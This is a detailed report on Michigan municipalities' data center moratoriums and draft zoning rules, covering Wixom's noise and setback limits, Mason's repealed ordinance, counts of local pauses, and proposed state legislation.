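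The parcels are small for the buildings these limits allow. The eight parcels total 15 to 20 acres, or about two acres each, and Michigan State owns two of them. A single-story building of 250,000 square feet would cover almost six acres, so even a large standard center would need several floors or several parcels. There would be almost nowhere to build a hyperscale center. Saline Township's lack of industrial land caused similar trouble. East Lansing's rules would be easier to defend because smaller data centers could still be built there, and a nearly built-out city can plausibly argue that it has no appropriate location for a huge one.

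Bartley expects any larger project to need a rezoning, which would give the council a vote. Rezoning would give the city more control than the special use permit that the workgroup also recommends, because officials must approve a special use that meets the written standards.

Staff could have introduced an ordinance on November 17 at the earliest, but Bartley thought the process might run into late December or early 2027. As of early December, there were no reports that a draft had reached the council. The planning commission and the council both still have to hold hearings, so the city has little time to spare before March 17. Another extension would take the pause past a year.

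Other places had similar deadlines. *Pontiac's data center moratorium expires in January* (Sherman, 2026) reported that Pontiac's leaders were hurrying in September to finish rules before their pause ended in January. Lowell Township, which had rejected a pause, got a draft sooner. An advisory committee presented a proposed ordinance of nearly 30 pages on November 16, according to *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (Meyer, 2026).

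### What goes into an ordinance

Wixom's planning commission discussed data centers at seven meetings between December 2025 and June 2026. The resulting draft ordinance, the City of Wixom's *An Ordinance to Amend the Wixom Code of Ordinances* (2026), is dated June 3. The commission amended it on June 29 and sent it to the council. It is unclear whether the council has since adopted a final version, so the numbers below come from the June 3 draft.

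**Definition.** Wixom's rules would apply to any facility whose "primary function" is to house and run computer servers and related equipment, but not to server rooms that are incidental to another business. The rules set no minimum size, so a small data center would face the same rules as a hyperscale one. McKenna, the firm that Gibraltar hired, wrote a draft for Williamstown Township, east of Lansing. The draft, *Zoning Revisions Regarding Data Centers* (2026), separates enterprise and "edge" centers, which are small and close to their users, from hyperscale and colocation centers. The City of Howell's council introduced an ordinance in November on "high resource demand facilities", which include data centers, according to WHMI's *High Resource Demand Facilities Ordinance Drafted In City Of Howell*.

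Howell's label is closer to what residents object to than East Lansing's, which is based on floor area. The planned Saline Township data center would draw 1,400 MW in about 2.2 million square feet. At that density, a 100 MW data center would need about 155,000 square feet, and East Lansing would classify it as standard rather than hyperscale.

Wixom's June draft would allow data centers only in the city's two industrial districts, M-1 and M-2, and its industrial research office district. They would be a special land use there, so neighbors would get a public hearing, unlike the neighbors of Project Flex in Lyon Township. The city seems to have dropped the research office district later, since the agenda for the City of Wixom's *Regular City Council Meeting* (2026) of July 14 mentions only M-1 and M-2.

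**Setbacks.** No building, generator or other mechanical equipment could stand within 500 feet of a residential property line. Dennis Griffin, whose company wants to build in Wixom, told the planning commission that 300 feet was usual. Commissioner Michael Dornan acknowledged a "setback creep" from 300 feet to 500 in the communities he had studied, according to draft minutes of the June 1 meeting (City of Wixom, *Planning Commission Meeting*, 2026).

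**Noise.** The city hired an acoustic consultant, Nathan Sevener of Soundscape Engineering, to help write the noise rules. He explained that ordinary A-weighted decibels (dBA) give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. A data center could therefore meet a dBA limit while its cooling equipment produced a deep hum, which carries farther than higher-pitched sound. C-weighted decibels (dBC) discount low sounds much less, so Wixom and East Lansing propose limits in both units. Mason's repealed ordinance had only a dBA limit.

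| Limit beside homes | Wixom, June draft | East Lansing, October proposal | Mason, repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 55 dBA, 70 dBC | 55 dBA, 65 dBC | 55 dBA |
| Night | 45 dBA, 60 dBC | 45 dBA, 55 dBC | 55 dBA |
| Averaging period | One hour | Not announced | 24 hours |
| Penalty for a steady tone | 10 decibels | None announced | None reported |

Under Mason's rule, a data center could run at 55 dBA all night, ten decibels above the other two cities' limits. One that normally ran at 50 dBA could also reach 67 dBA for an hour every day, because the quieter hours would bring the average down.

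Wixom would require the developer to submit a computer model of the noise with the application, refine it with data for the actual equipment before getting a building permit, and measure the real sound before opening. The city could demand audits afterwards at the operator's expense. East Lansing's workgroup wants a new noise study every year from a firm the city chooses.

**Water.** Wixom would require air-cooled, hybrid or closed-loop systems unless the applicant showed that it needed something else, and the planning commission could cap the use of city water. East Lansing's workgroup plans to suggest a ban on evaporative cooling. Bartley said East Lansing and neighboring Meridian Township together use 11.6 million gallons of water a day. A data center that used 5 million gallons a day, the top of the state's range, would add 43% to that.

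In Wixom, operators could test generators only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, excluding holidays. An applicant would need a letter from the electric utility confirming available capacity and identifying any upgrades, and would pay for any utility work the project required. East Lansing proposes that data centers get their electricity from the Lansing Board of Water and Light. That would probably rule out a data center that makes most of its own power, as Raeden planned to do in Gibraltar. Altmann noted that East Lansing has no representative on the utility's board to argue about rates.

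Wixom's draft calls for a plan to shut the facility, remove the equipment and restore or reuse the site, but doesn't expressly require any money for this. East Lansing's workgroup recommends a decommissioning bond, which the city could collect on if the owner went bankrupt. Wixom's draft is weaker on this point because a plan alone would be little help in a bankruptcy.

East Lansing is also considering limits on nondisclosure agreements between applicants and city officials, if its attorney confirms that the city can impose them. Zoning standards don't address secrecy, which caused much of the anger in Dorr Township and Gibraltar.

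### A 100 MW project under Wixom's draft

Suppose a developer proposed a 100 MW data center on a square 54-acre site, the same size as the one on South Wixom Road. At the Saline Township density, a single-story building would cover about 3.6 acres. Cooling equipment, generators and a substation would need additional land.

A closed-loop design could easily satisfy the water rules. Raeden expected to use at most 600 gallons a day for a data center of the same power. The traffic, security and decommissioning plans would add costs but would not stop the project.

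The setback would probably not stop it either. The site would be about 1,530 feet on a side. If homes stood on one side, across a 100-foot-wide road, the developer would lose a strip 400 feet deep and keep about 40 acres. With homes across such roads on all four sides, about 12 acres would remain, which would be tight but perhaps workable. On a 38-acre site, the low end of the city's range for its largest available properties, the same arrangement would leave just over five acres.

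The draft also forbids data centers "adjacent to" residential property but does not define the term. If it means sharing a boundary, one residential lot next door could disqualify a site. Vacant land also counts if it is zoned residential. Griffin told the commission that the housing near his site was not yet under construction.

The noise limit would be much more restrictive. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 100 MW data center would need about 50 cooling units if each removed 2 MW of heat. Fifty equally loud units are together 17 decibels louder than one, so to stay within 45 dBA at night, each unit could contribute only 28 dBA at the homes' property line.

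If the machines produced a steady tone, the limit would fall to 35 dBA and each unit's share to 18 dBA, far below a whisper. The site is too narrow to cut the sound by ten decibels through distance alone. Sound from a compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so the equipment would have to move from 500 feet away to nearly 1,600, more than the site's width. Griffin's suggestion to move his building back to 750 feet in return for permission to build higher would gain only about 3.5 decibels. The developer would have to buy quieter equipment or build sound walls, which the draft limits to 25 feet above the ground. Sevener warned that a wall helps less the farther a listener is behind it.

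Griffin said the table's limits could "probably never be realistically met". That seems too pessimistic for the basic limits, since the first noise study for Project Flex, a larger campus, predicted 44 dBA, though without the generators. Griffin is more convincing about the penalty for tones. Sevener told the commission that a daytime limit of 55 or 60 dBA was very common but a ten-decibel penalty was less so. He had also offered 60 dBA by day and 50 by night as an option. The draft dated two days later combined the stricter limits with the full penalty.

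Griffin also asked why a data center should have to be quieter than the factories around it. The existing code allows 75 decibels in industrial districts and 60 elsewhere. One answer is that the noise table protects only homes, institutions and parks, so its limits don't apply just because a factory is next door. Another is that data centers run all night, a concern Dornan said he took "very, very seriously".

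The rules also interact. Closed-loop cooling relies on fans, so the water standard makes the noise standard harder to meet.

Generator testing would be manageable, since testing each of 25 generators for an hour would take 25 of the roughly 170 hours permitted each month. But the noise limits would apply whenever the generators ran, except during a power outage. Raeden's suggestion in Gibraltar, to switch to generators on hot days when the grid is short of power, would mean running many at once. Sevener said operators test generators one at a time because it is hard to meet the noise limits with all of them running. Using generators to relieve the grid would probably be illegal or very expensive in Wixom.

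The developer's remaining obstacle is getting the letter from DTE. Wixom has an underused substation at a former Ford site, but DTE declined to tell Planet Detroit (2026) whether it had excess capacity. Griffin said his company had an agreement with the utility and would share it "when the time is right". The draft does not cap a project's demand, so a letter listing the necessary upgrades might be enough.

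A 100 MW project could therefore probably pass if its developer chose a site away from homes and paid for quiet cooling. Wixom Industrial One claims in its lawsuit that nobody could build a data center under the proposed rules, and the tone penalty is probably its best evidence.

### Mason's rules and their repeal

Mason wrote its data center rules before anyone applied, as planners usually advise. According to WKAR (2026), the city paused data centers in the meantime, proposed a Technology Innovation district in January with requirements for utilities, setbacks and site design, and took online comments until January 26. More than 100 people commented, about half of them city residents.

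The council adopted the ordinance 5 to 2 on February 2, after an hour and 45 minutes of almost entirely hostile comment. WKAR's *Mason passes new rules for data centers over public outcry* (2026) reports that resident Megan Short called the ordinance "the welcome mat" for data centers and wanted projects to require a special use permit. City staff saw the ordinance as protection because they believed that rejecting it would not keep data centers out and would only leave them under an "outdated framework" meant for ordinary industry.

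Staff accepted some of the public's suggestions. Developers would have to estimate their water use, show that there was enough electricity, assess the effects on air and wildlife, and pay at least the household rate for water. Staff rejected stricter noise limits because suburbs are already noisier than the countryside. They also rejected large setbacks from homes and schools because these would leave no site in the city, which they called "de facto exclusionary zoning". Councilmember Jerry Schaffer spent nearly an hour proposing more than two dozen further amendments. All failed except one that raised the height of an earth berm.

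The staff were right that Mason cannot legally ban data centers by declining to write rules for them. But the opponents had reasonable objections to these particular rules. A special use permit would have guaranteed a hearing on each project, and the 24-hour noise average was weak. Naming data centers as an allowed use also gives up the argument that the old code never permitted them, which Wixom deliberately preserved in its moratorium. It is less clear that rules attract developers. The Lansing State Journal reported that a hyperscale developer had been looking at land in or near Mason, but nothing published shows that the ordinance drew it there. In Dorr Township, however, Microsoft said it wanted to see the rules before presenting a plan.

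Residents started a petition for a referendum. Mayor Russell Whipple said that waiting for the vote would suspend the ordinance and leave the city unable to act for about five months, so the council repealed the ordinance on Monday, March 16, to draft stricter rules. (*New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* [Thompson and Richesin, 2026] gives March 17.) By the staff's reasoning, though, the repeal put data centers back under the old industrial framework until the city wrote new rules.

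Altmann's plan to begin with strict rules in East Lansing looks like a sensible response to this and to the protests in Lansing, which adopted its own pause in July (Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026)). But there is a limit to how strict a municipality can be. In northern Michigan, Hayes Township's *Data Center Advisory Committee 8-5-26 Meeting Summary* (2026) describes a search for requirements that "would cripple any potential development proposed" through both cost and delay. That document would be very useful to a developer alleging exclusionary zoning. Wixom's tone penalty may be too strict, but the city can at least point to an engineer's advice and a stated purpose of protecting people's sleep and hearing.

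Mason held a town hall on data centers on September 14. In October the city postponed a complete rewrite of its zoning ordinance until 2027, when new council members will be in office, according to *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated* (Roth, 2026). East Lansing, which started after Mason had finished, may now have rules before Mason does.

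## How many Michigan communities paused and what the state did

Michigan communities began pausing data centers in the summer of 2025 and continued after the March 2026 votes. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, adopted a one-year pause in June 2025 after a dispute over noise from bitcoin mining in nearby Dafter Township, according to *Michigan Moratoria*. By the end of June 2026, at least 52 Michigan communities had adopted a moratorium, and a University of Michigan survey suggests that the number was higher. Some state lawmakers introduced bills to pause data centers statewide, but by early December there were no reports of a vote on them.

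### Counting the pauses

In early February, the nonprofit news site Bridge Michigan counted at least 19 communities that had passed or proposed a moratorium. On February 20, WKAR reported the same number, but counted only moratoriums already in force. A week later, WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) reported at least 27. The increase came mostly from reporters catching up with older votes. Of the 25 confirmed moratoriums the tracker lists, only the one in Big Rapids Township dates from that week. The tracker did not yet include Dorr Township, which had voted the night before.

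The most thorough news count is an MLive tally of 51 cities and townships, published on April 28 in Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up* (2026). They covered 1,466 square miles, or 2.5% of Michigan's land. The total is almost surely an undercount, according to the story. *Michigan Moratoria*, compiled at about the same time, has only 34 entries, including a tribe, a water utility, and proposals in Detroit and Lowell Township that had not taken effect. It omits Dorr, Lyon Township, Ypsilanti, Gibraltar, East Lansing, Portage and Wixom.

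WKAR was still using MLive's figures in late May. Michigan Public reported about 50 communities on June 10 and at least 52 on June 29.

| Date (2026) | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Bridge Michigan | At least 19 | Passed or proposed |
| February 20 | WKAR | At least 19 | In force |
| February 27 | WKAR | At least 27, with 25 confirmed | In force |
| April 28 | Macomb Daily, from MLive | 51 | Passed by cities and townships |
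| Late April | *Michigan Moratoria* | 34 | Local, tribal and utility measures, including proposals |
| June 29 | Michigan Public | At least 52 | Enacted |

No newer statewide count has appeared. Lansing, Garfield Township, Kalamazoo and Richland Township adopted pauses after June, and some of the early six-month pauses have passed their original end dates, so the number in force in December 2026 could be above or below 52.

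### The university survey

The University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) surveys officials from the state's counties, townships, cities and villages. Its spring 2026 survey ran from March 30 to June 9, and 72% of jurisdictions responded (CLOSUP, *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey Homepage*, 2026). *Survey* (French, 2026) gives the number of responding jurisdictions as 1,328.

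In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, 39% of officials said their jurisdiction had a moratorium on large-scale data centers, and 33% said it was considering one.

| Jurisdiction | Has a moratorium | Considering one | Not considering one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 33% | 24% |
| County | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| Township | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| City | 40% | 14% | 43% |
| Village | 14% | 19% | 57% |
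| Under 1,500 people | 19% | 42% | 31% |
| 1,500 to 5,000 | 38% | 40% | 19% |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| 10,001 to 30,000 | 53% | 23% | 22% |
| Over 30,000 | 59% | 12% | 28% |

If all 1,328 jurisdictions answered, 39% would be about 518 moratoriums, ten times Michigan Public's count from the same month. Reporters surely missed some votes in small townships, but they are unlikely to have missed nine out of ten.

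More likely, CLOSUP asked only some of the officials this question, perhaps those in places where data centers had already come up. Its table doesn't include the number of respondents, but some of the percentages look odd for the whole state. Most Michigan counties leave zoning to their townships and cities, so it would be strange if 74% of counties were considering a moratorium. In southeast Michigan, 64% of officials reported having one. But MLive found moratoriums in 14 local governments in Washtenaw County, only about half of the total there, and the rest of the region had less reason to act than Washtenaw, which includes Saline Township.

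Some officials may also have counted pauses their boards had discussed but not yet adopted. The true number of communities with a pause in early June was probably well above 52 and well below 518.

News counts lagged behind the actual total. French's September 22 article in Bridge Michigan reported that at least 18 local governments had passed or proposed a pause, fewer than the outlet had counted in February.

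The survey also suggests that moratoriums are a poor measure of hostility to data centers. French reports that 40% of officials from urban areas thought the benefits of large data centers outweighed the costs, compared with 12% of rural officials. Yet 74% of urban places had a moratorium, compared with 32% of rural ones. Another 43% of rural officials said their communities were considering a pause. Cities probably have more moratoriums because they have planners and lawyers on staff who can prepare one quickly.

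### How pauses spread

A data center project in a neighboring community often prompted a vote. Most of the 14 Washtenaw communities acted after Saline Township's data center won approval. The village of Romeo, north of Detroit, paused after the developer Prologis proposed a 312-acre data center in neighboring Washington Township. *Michigan Moratoria* lists at least eight places that had no known project of their own when they voted.

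Howell Township, between Detroit and Lansing, gave other towns an encouraging example. It adopted a six-month pause in November 2025 while considering a $1 billion data center, reportedly for Meta, on about 1,000 acres. The developers withdrew the next month and said publicly that they wanted to honor the moratorium.

Towns also shared many advisers. Shanna Draheim, policy director of the Michigan Municipal League, told Bridge Michigan that local officials began calling within months of the 2024 tax breaks. The league told them it was "OK to pump the brakes" and now offers guidance on its *Data Centers* page. The Graham Sustainability Institute's *Data Center Guidebook* (2026) gives planners zoning recommendations. Some towns, such as Dorr and Gaines Townships, shared a lawyer. Sharing advice saves small townships money, but it can also spread weaknesses between moratoriums, such as the phrase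 "blanket prohibition" in both Gibraltar's and Wixom's.

In northeastern Michigan, Alpena County's commissioners passed a resolution urging local governments to adopt data center moratoriums, and a regional planning council recommended one to Alpena Township. The township board voted for a one-year pause on November 23, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026). The township already had a small data center in a former bank building with ordinary air conditioning. Supervisor Abbi Kaszubowski said it was not the kind that used a lot of water, but the pause would apply to an application for a similar one.

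Communities probably paused most often because they feared being caught without rules for data centers. The municipal lawyer Michael Homier told MLive that a zoning ordinance from 20 years ago would not have been written with a data center of 2 million square feet in mind. Sterling Heights, a Detroit suburb that paused in February, wrote its zoning in 1978. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan said some old ordinances do allow data centers, but in office districts, where a small one would fit and a hyperscale one would not.

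Amanda Nimke, the supervisor of Sylvan Township, near Chelsea, said of her township's pause, "We clearly can't stop them, but we can control them." Each new pause gave towns without one more reason to worry, because a developer turned away by one township could try the next.

### Detroit and Lansing

Detroit, Michigan's largest city, asked for a pause but did not adopt one. On March 17 its city council voted 6 to 2 for a resolution asking Mayor Mary Sheffield's administration to issue no data center permits for two years. The city would use the time to study the electric grid, water, noise, land use and the economic effects. Councilmember Scott Benson, who led the effort, told Ferretti that he was "neither pro nor con" on data centers.

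Marcell Todd, the director of the City Planning Commission, supported the request because Detroit's zoning had no rules for data centers. City departments had met in February and recommended seeking a moratorium. Councilmember Latisha Johnson said a developer had already pitched a data center for a city development site.

The two opponents objected to the two-year length. Council President James Tate thought six months to a year would be enough. Coleman Young II said that anyone could use ChatGPT to "figure out this information in two minutes", as Michigan Public reported. Detroit could use ChatGPT to summarize what other cities require, but not to find out how much spare power a particular substation has. Tate's criticism was better, since two years is long by the standards municipal lawyers describe.

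A spokesperson said Sheffield would "fully vet the request" and decide in the best interest of Detroiters. Sheffield had not announced a moratorium by September 1, when environmental groups were still calling for one. By then Benson expected a draft ordinance from the planning commission within weeks, according to *Environmental groups call for Detroit data center moratorium as city develops ordinance* (Allnutt, 2026). Going straight to an ordinance may have been the safer choice, because if a resolution can't suspend a zoning ordinance, an instruction from the mayor to withhold permits probably can't either.

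In April, the company Deep Green dropped its plan for a $120 million data center in downtown Lansing after months of opposition. The project still prompted a moratorium, which Councilmember Ryan Kost drafted that month and the council passed 7 to 1 in July. It lasts 182 days, from July 27, 2026, to January 25, 2027, according to Michigan Public. Councilmember Deyanira Nevarez Martinez is drafting rules that would require conditional approval for every data center, even on industrial land.

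Jeremy Garza cast the only vote against Lansing's pause. He pointed out that other companies also make noise and use water, and asked why the council wasn't stopping all development. Lyon Township had partly addressed this objection in March by extending its pause to other very large buildings. Supporters of Lansing's pause could reply that the city's zoning already dealt with ordinary factories and warehouses.

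### The economic case against pausing

Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told MLive that a moratorium signals to the industry that a community "might not be the best place" for a multibillion-dollar investment. Companies make these investment decisions every day, he said, so a longer pause reduces a community's chance of attracting a project. Michigan Chamber's *Data Centers in Michigan Report Overview* (2026) argues that decisions made in the next 12 to 24 months will shape the state's future for decades. A one-year pause would take up at least half of that period. But the state's tax exemption remains open to new projects until the end of 2029, which suggests there is more time than the chamber claims.

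In Lansing, the regional chamber of commerce told FOX 47 News that a moratorium "might as well be a closed sign" on the capital's front door. Jason Brown, who represented the building trades union UA Local 333 at the council meeting, said it made the city look unwilling to hear new ideas for growth. Kost replied that many other communities had done the same. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu said she would rather not "build the plane while I'm flying it". Nicole Keway Biber of Clean Water Action said it would be good if protections for water, air and quiet drove a developer away.

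*Data Centers in Michigan* (2026), by the Michigan policy research group Citizens Research Council, describes the economic benefits of data centers as modest and concentrated in construction. This weakens the promise of permanent jobs but does not refute Brown's argument, because his members do construction work.

Tax revenue is a stronger reason to want a data center. Van Buren Township estimates that Google's will bring in an average of $9.3 million a year for all local taxing bodies over its first 12 years, including $1.8 million for the township. Those figures assume that Google pays half the usual industrial property tax. Citizens Research Council's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) warns that towns may regret turning such projects away if proposals later become rare. It advises limiting a moratorium to large data centers, because a broader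 one can block small, harmless facilities that serve local businesses.

It is unclear how much investment the moratoriums have deterred. Tietz believes they deter it, and so does Marjorie Steele, an activist who opposes data centers and told MLive she already saw a "chilling effect". Both have a motive to believe this, since he wants fewer moratoriums and she wants more. DTE's chief executive, who had an interest in reassuring investors, said in February that local moratoriums had "no impact" on the utility's pipeline of projects.

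In the two best-known withdrawals, the developers faced public opposition that would probably have delayed them even without a moratorium. The Howell Township developers cited the moratorium, but they also faced fierce opposition to a rezoning they needed. Deep Green left Lansing before there was any moratorium. Steve DelBianco of the trade group NetChoice told Bridge Michigan that companies look for "communities that want us".

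Mills told MLive that more than 1,300 Michigan jurisdictions have zoning power, so the 51 in the tally were fewer than 4% of them. That share understates the effect on developers, who need land near strong transmission lines. Mills thinks electricity may limit the number of large data centers in Michigan more than moratoriums do. By late April, only two projects, in Saline and Van Buren Townships, had asked state regulators to approve their power contracts.

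### The bills in Lansing

Representative Jennifer Wortz, a Republican from rural southern Michigan, introduced House Bill 5594 on February 26, the day of Dorr's vote. Six Republicans and four Democrats sponsored it, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5594* (2026). It and House Bills 5595 and 5596 would together have stopped state agencies and local governments from approving new data centers until April 1, 2027. They would also have stopped new data centers from opening during that time and kept the Michigan Public Service Commission from approving their power agreements.

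A state law like this would have spared towns the legal risks of acting alone, because a township could not be at fault for refusing to process a site plan that state law forbade it to approve.

Wortz told Planet Detroit that she was not opposed to data centers but worried about farmland and about new wind, solar and battery projects in rural areas. She also wanted communities to have time to evaluate large projects, according to WLEN's *Data center moratorium introduced in Michigan*. Dylan Wegela, a Democrat who sponsored one of the bills, said that AI could eliminate jobs and help employers watch their workers. Gwen Klenke of the environmental group FracTracker Alliance wanted 15 to 18 months, because the available figures on each project came from its developer.

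Other bills would have changed the terms on which developers came to Michigan:

- House Bills 5396 to 5398 would have repealed the tax breaks.
- House Bill 5399 would have barred public officials from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers.
- Senate Bills 761 to 763 would have capped a data center's water consumption at 2 million gallons a day and required it to disclose its water and energy use.
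- House Bill 5882 would have regulated how local governments impose data center moratoriums, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5882* (2026).

The last of these could have settled which procedure a council must follow.

Supporters of repeal argued that the tax breaks could cost far more than expected. Bryan Smigielski of the Sierra Club cited Ohio, where the cost in 2025 was 11 times the original projection. The legislature's analysts had estimated that Michigan's tax breaks would cost at least $52.5 million and probably more than $90 million. The state had not granted any of the new exemptions by late June (Davidson, 2026, *Michigan lawmakers, local officials and residents renew push*).

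The statewide moratorium had little chance of passing. House Speaker Matt Hall, a Republican, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, both opposed it, and Whitmer's spokesperson promised that she would veto any bill that prevented economic growth. Wegela admitted to WKAR that he mainly wanted to force a debate. The House bills went to the Government Operations Committee. Republican Senator Jim Runestad introduced matching bills, which went to the Senate's Government Operations Committee. Davidson writes that leaders usually send bills there when they don't want them to pass.

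In June, Senate Democrats proposed a package that would limit water use, make data centers pay for their own energy supply and ban nondisclosure agreements. Its sponsors preferred to leave moratoriums to local governments. Runestad called the package "fluff" because it would not stop anything immediately. In July, Whitmer proposed making data centers pay their full costs, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Gov. Whitmer proposes new data center safeguards for Michigan* (2026).

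None of these measures was known to have become law by early December. Any that fail to pass by the end of 2026 will expire with the legislative session.

### After the November elections

Opposing data centers became politically safe for candidates. *Data center tensions simmer across the state* (Boesch, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents to a Michigan State University survey opposed hyperscale data centers in their communities, and that both major candidates for the U.S. Senate called for local moratoriums. Opponents of data centers had already won August primaries for Congress, the legislature and attorney general, according to *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* (Perkins, 2026).

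Jocelyn Benson, the Democratic candidate for governor, announced in June that she supports a statewide moratorium. She also endorsed the Senate Democrats' bills but said they did not go far enough (Briscoe, 2026, *Benson supports statewide moratorium on new data centers*). She proposed a public database of incoming developers and a ban on data centers that misuse the state's water. Her husband, Ryan Friedrichs, is a vice president at Related Digital, the company behind the Saline Township data center. He has promised to stay out of any state work.

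Benson won by nearly 11 percentage points on November 3, and Democrats took full control of the legislature, according to The Mining Journal's *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor's race* (2026). Whitmer and Hall, the two leaders who had blocked a statewide pause, will therefore lose that power in January, when Whitmer leaves office and Hall loses his majority. Allnutt (2026), in *What Michigan election results mean for data centers, DTE, clean energy*, also expects the results to affect how the state oversees its utilities.

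A statewide pause is still far from certain. The Senate Democrats who wrote the June package did not want one. Bill Ballenger, a former legislator, told Boesch that much of the pressure on politicians came from running for office. Sponsors would have to introduce new bills with a later end date, because the old ones would have ended the pause on April 1, 2027.

Under Michigan's constitution, a new law takes effect 90 days after the legislative session ends unless two thirds of each chamber vote to apply it sooner. Without Republican votes, a moratorium passed early in 2027 might not begin until 2028. The pauses in Lansing, Dorr, Gibraltar and East Lansing are all due to end before then.
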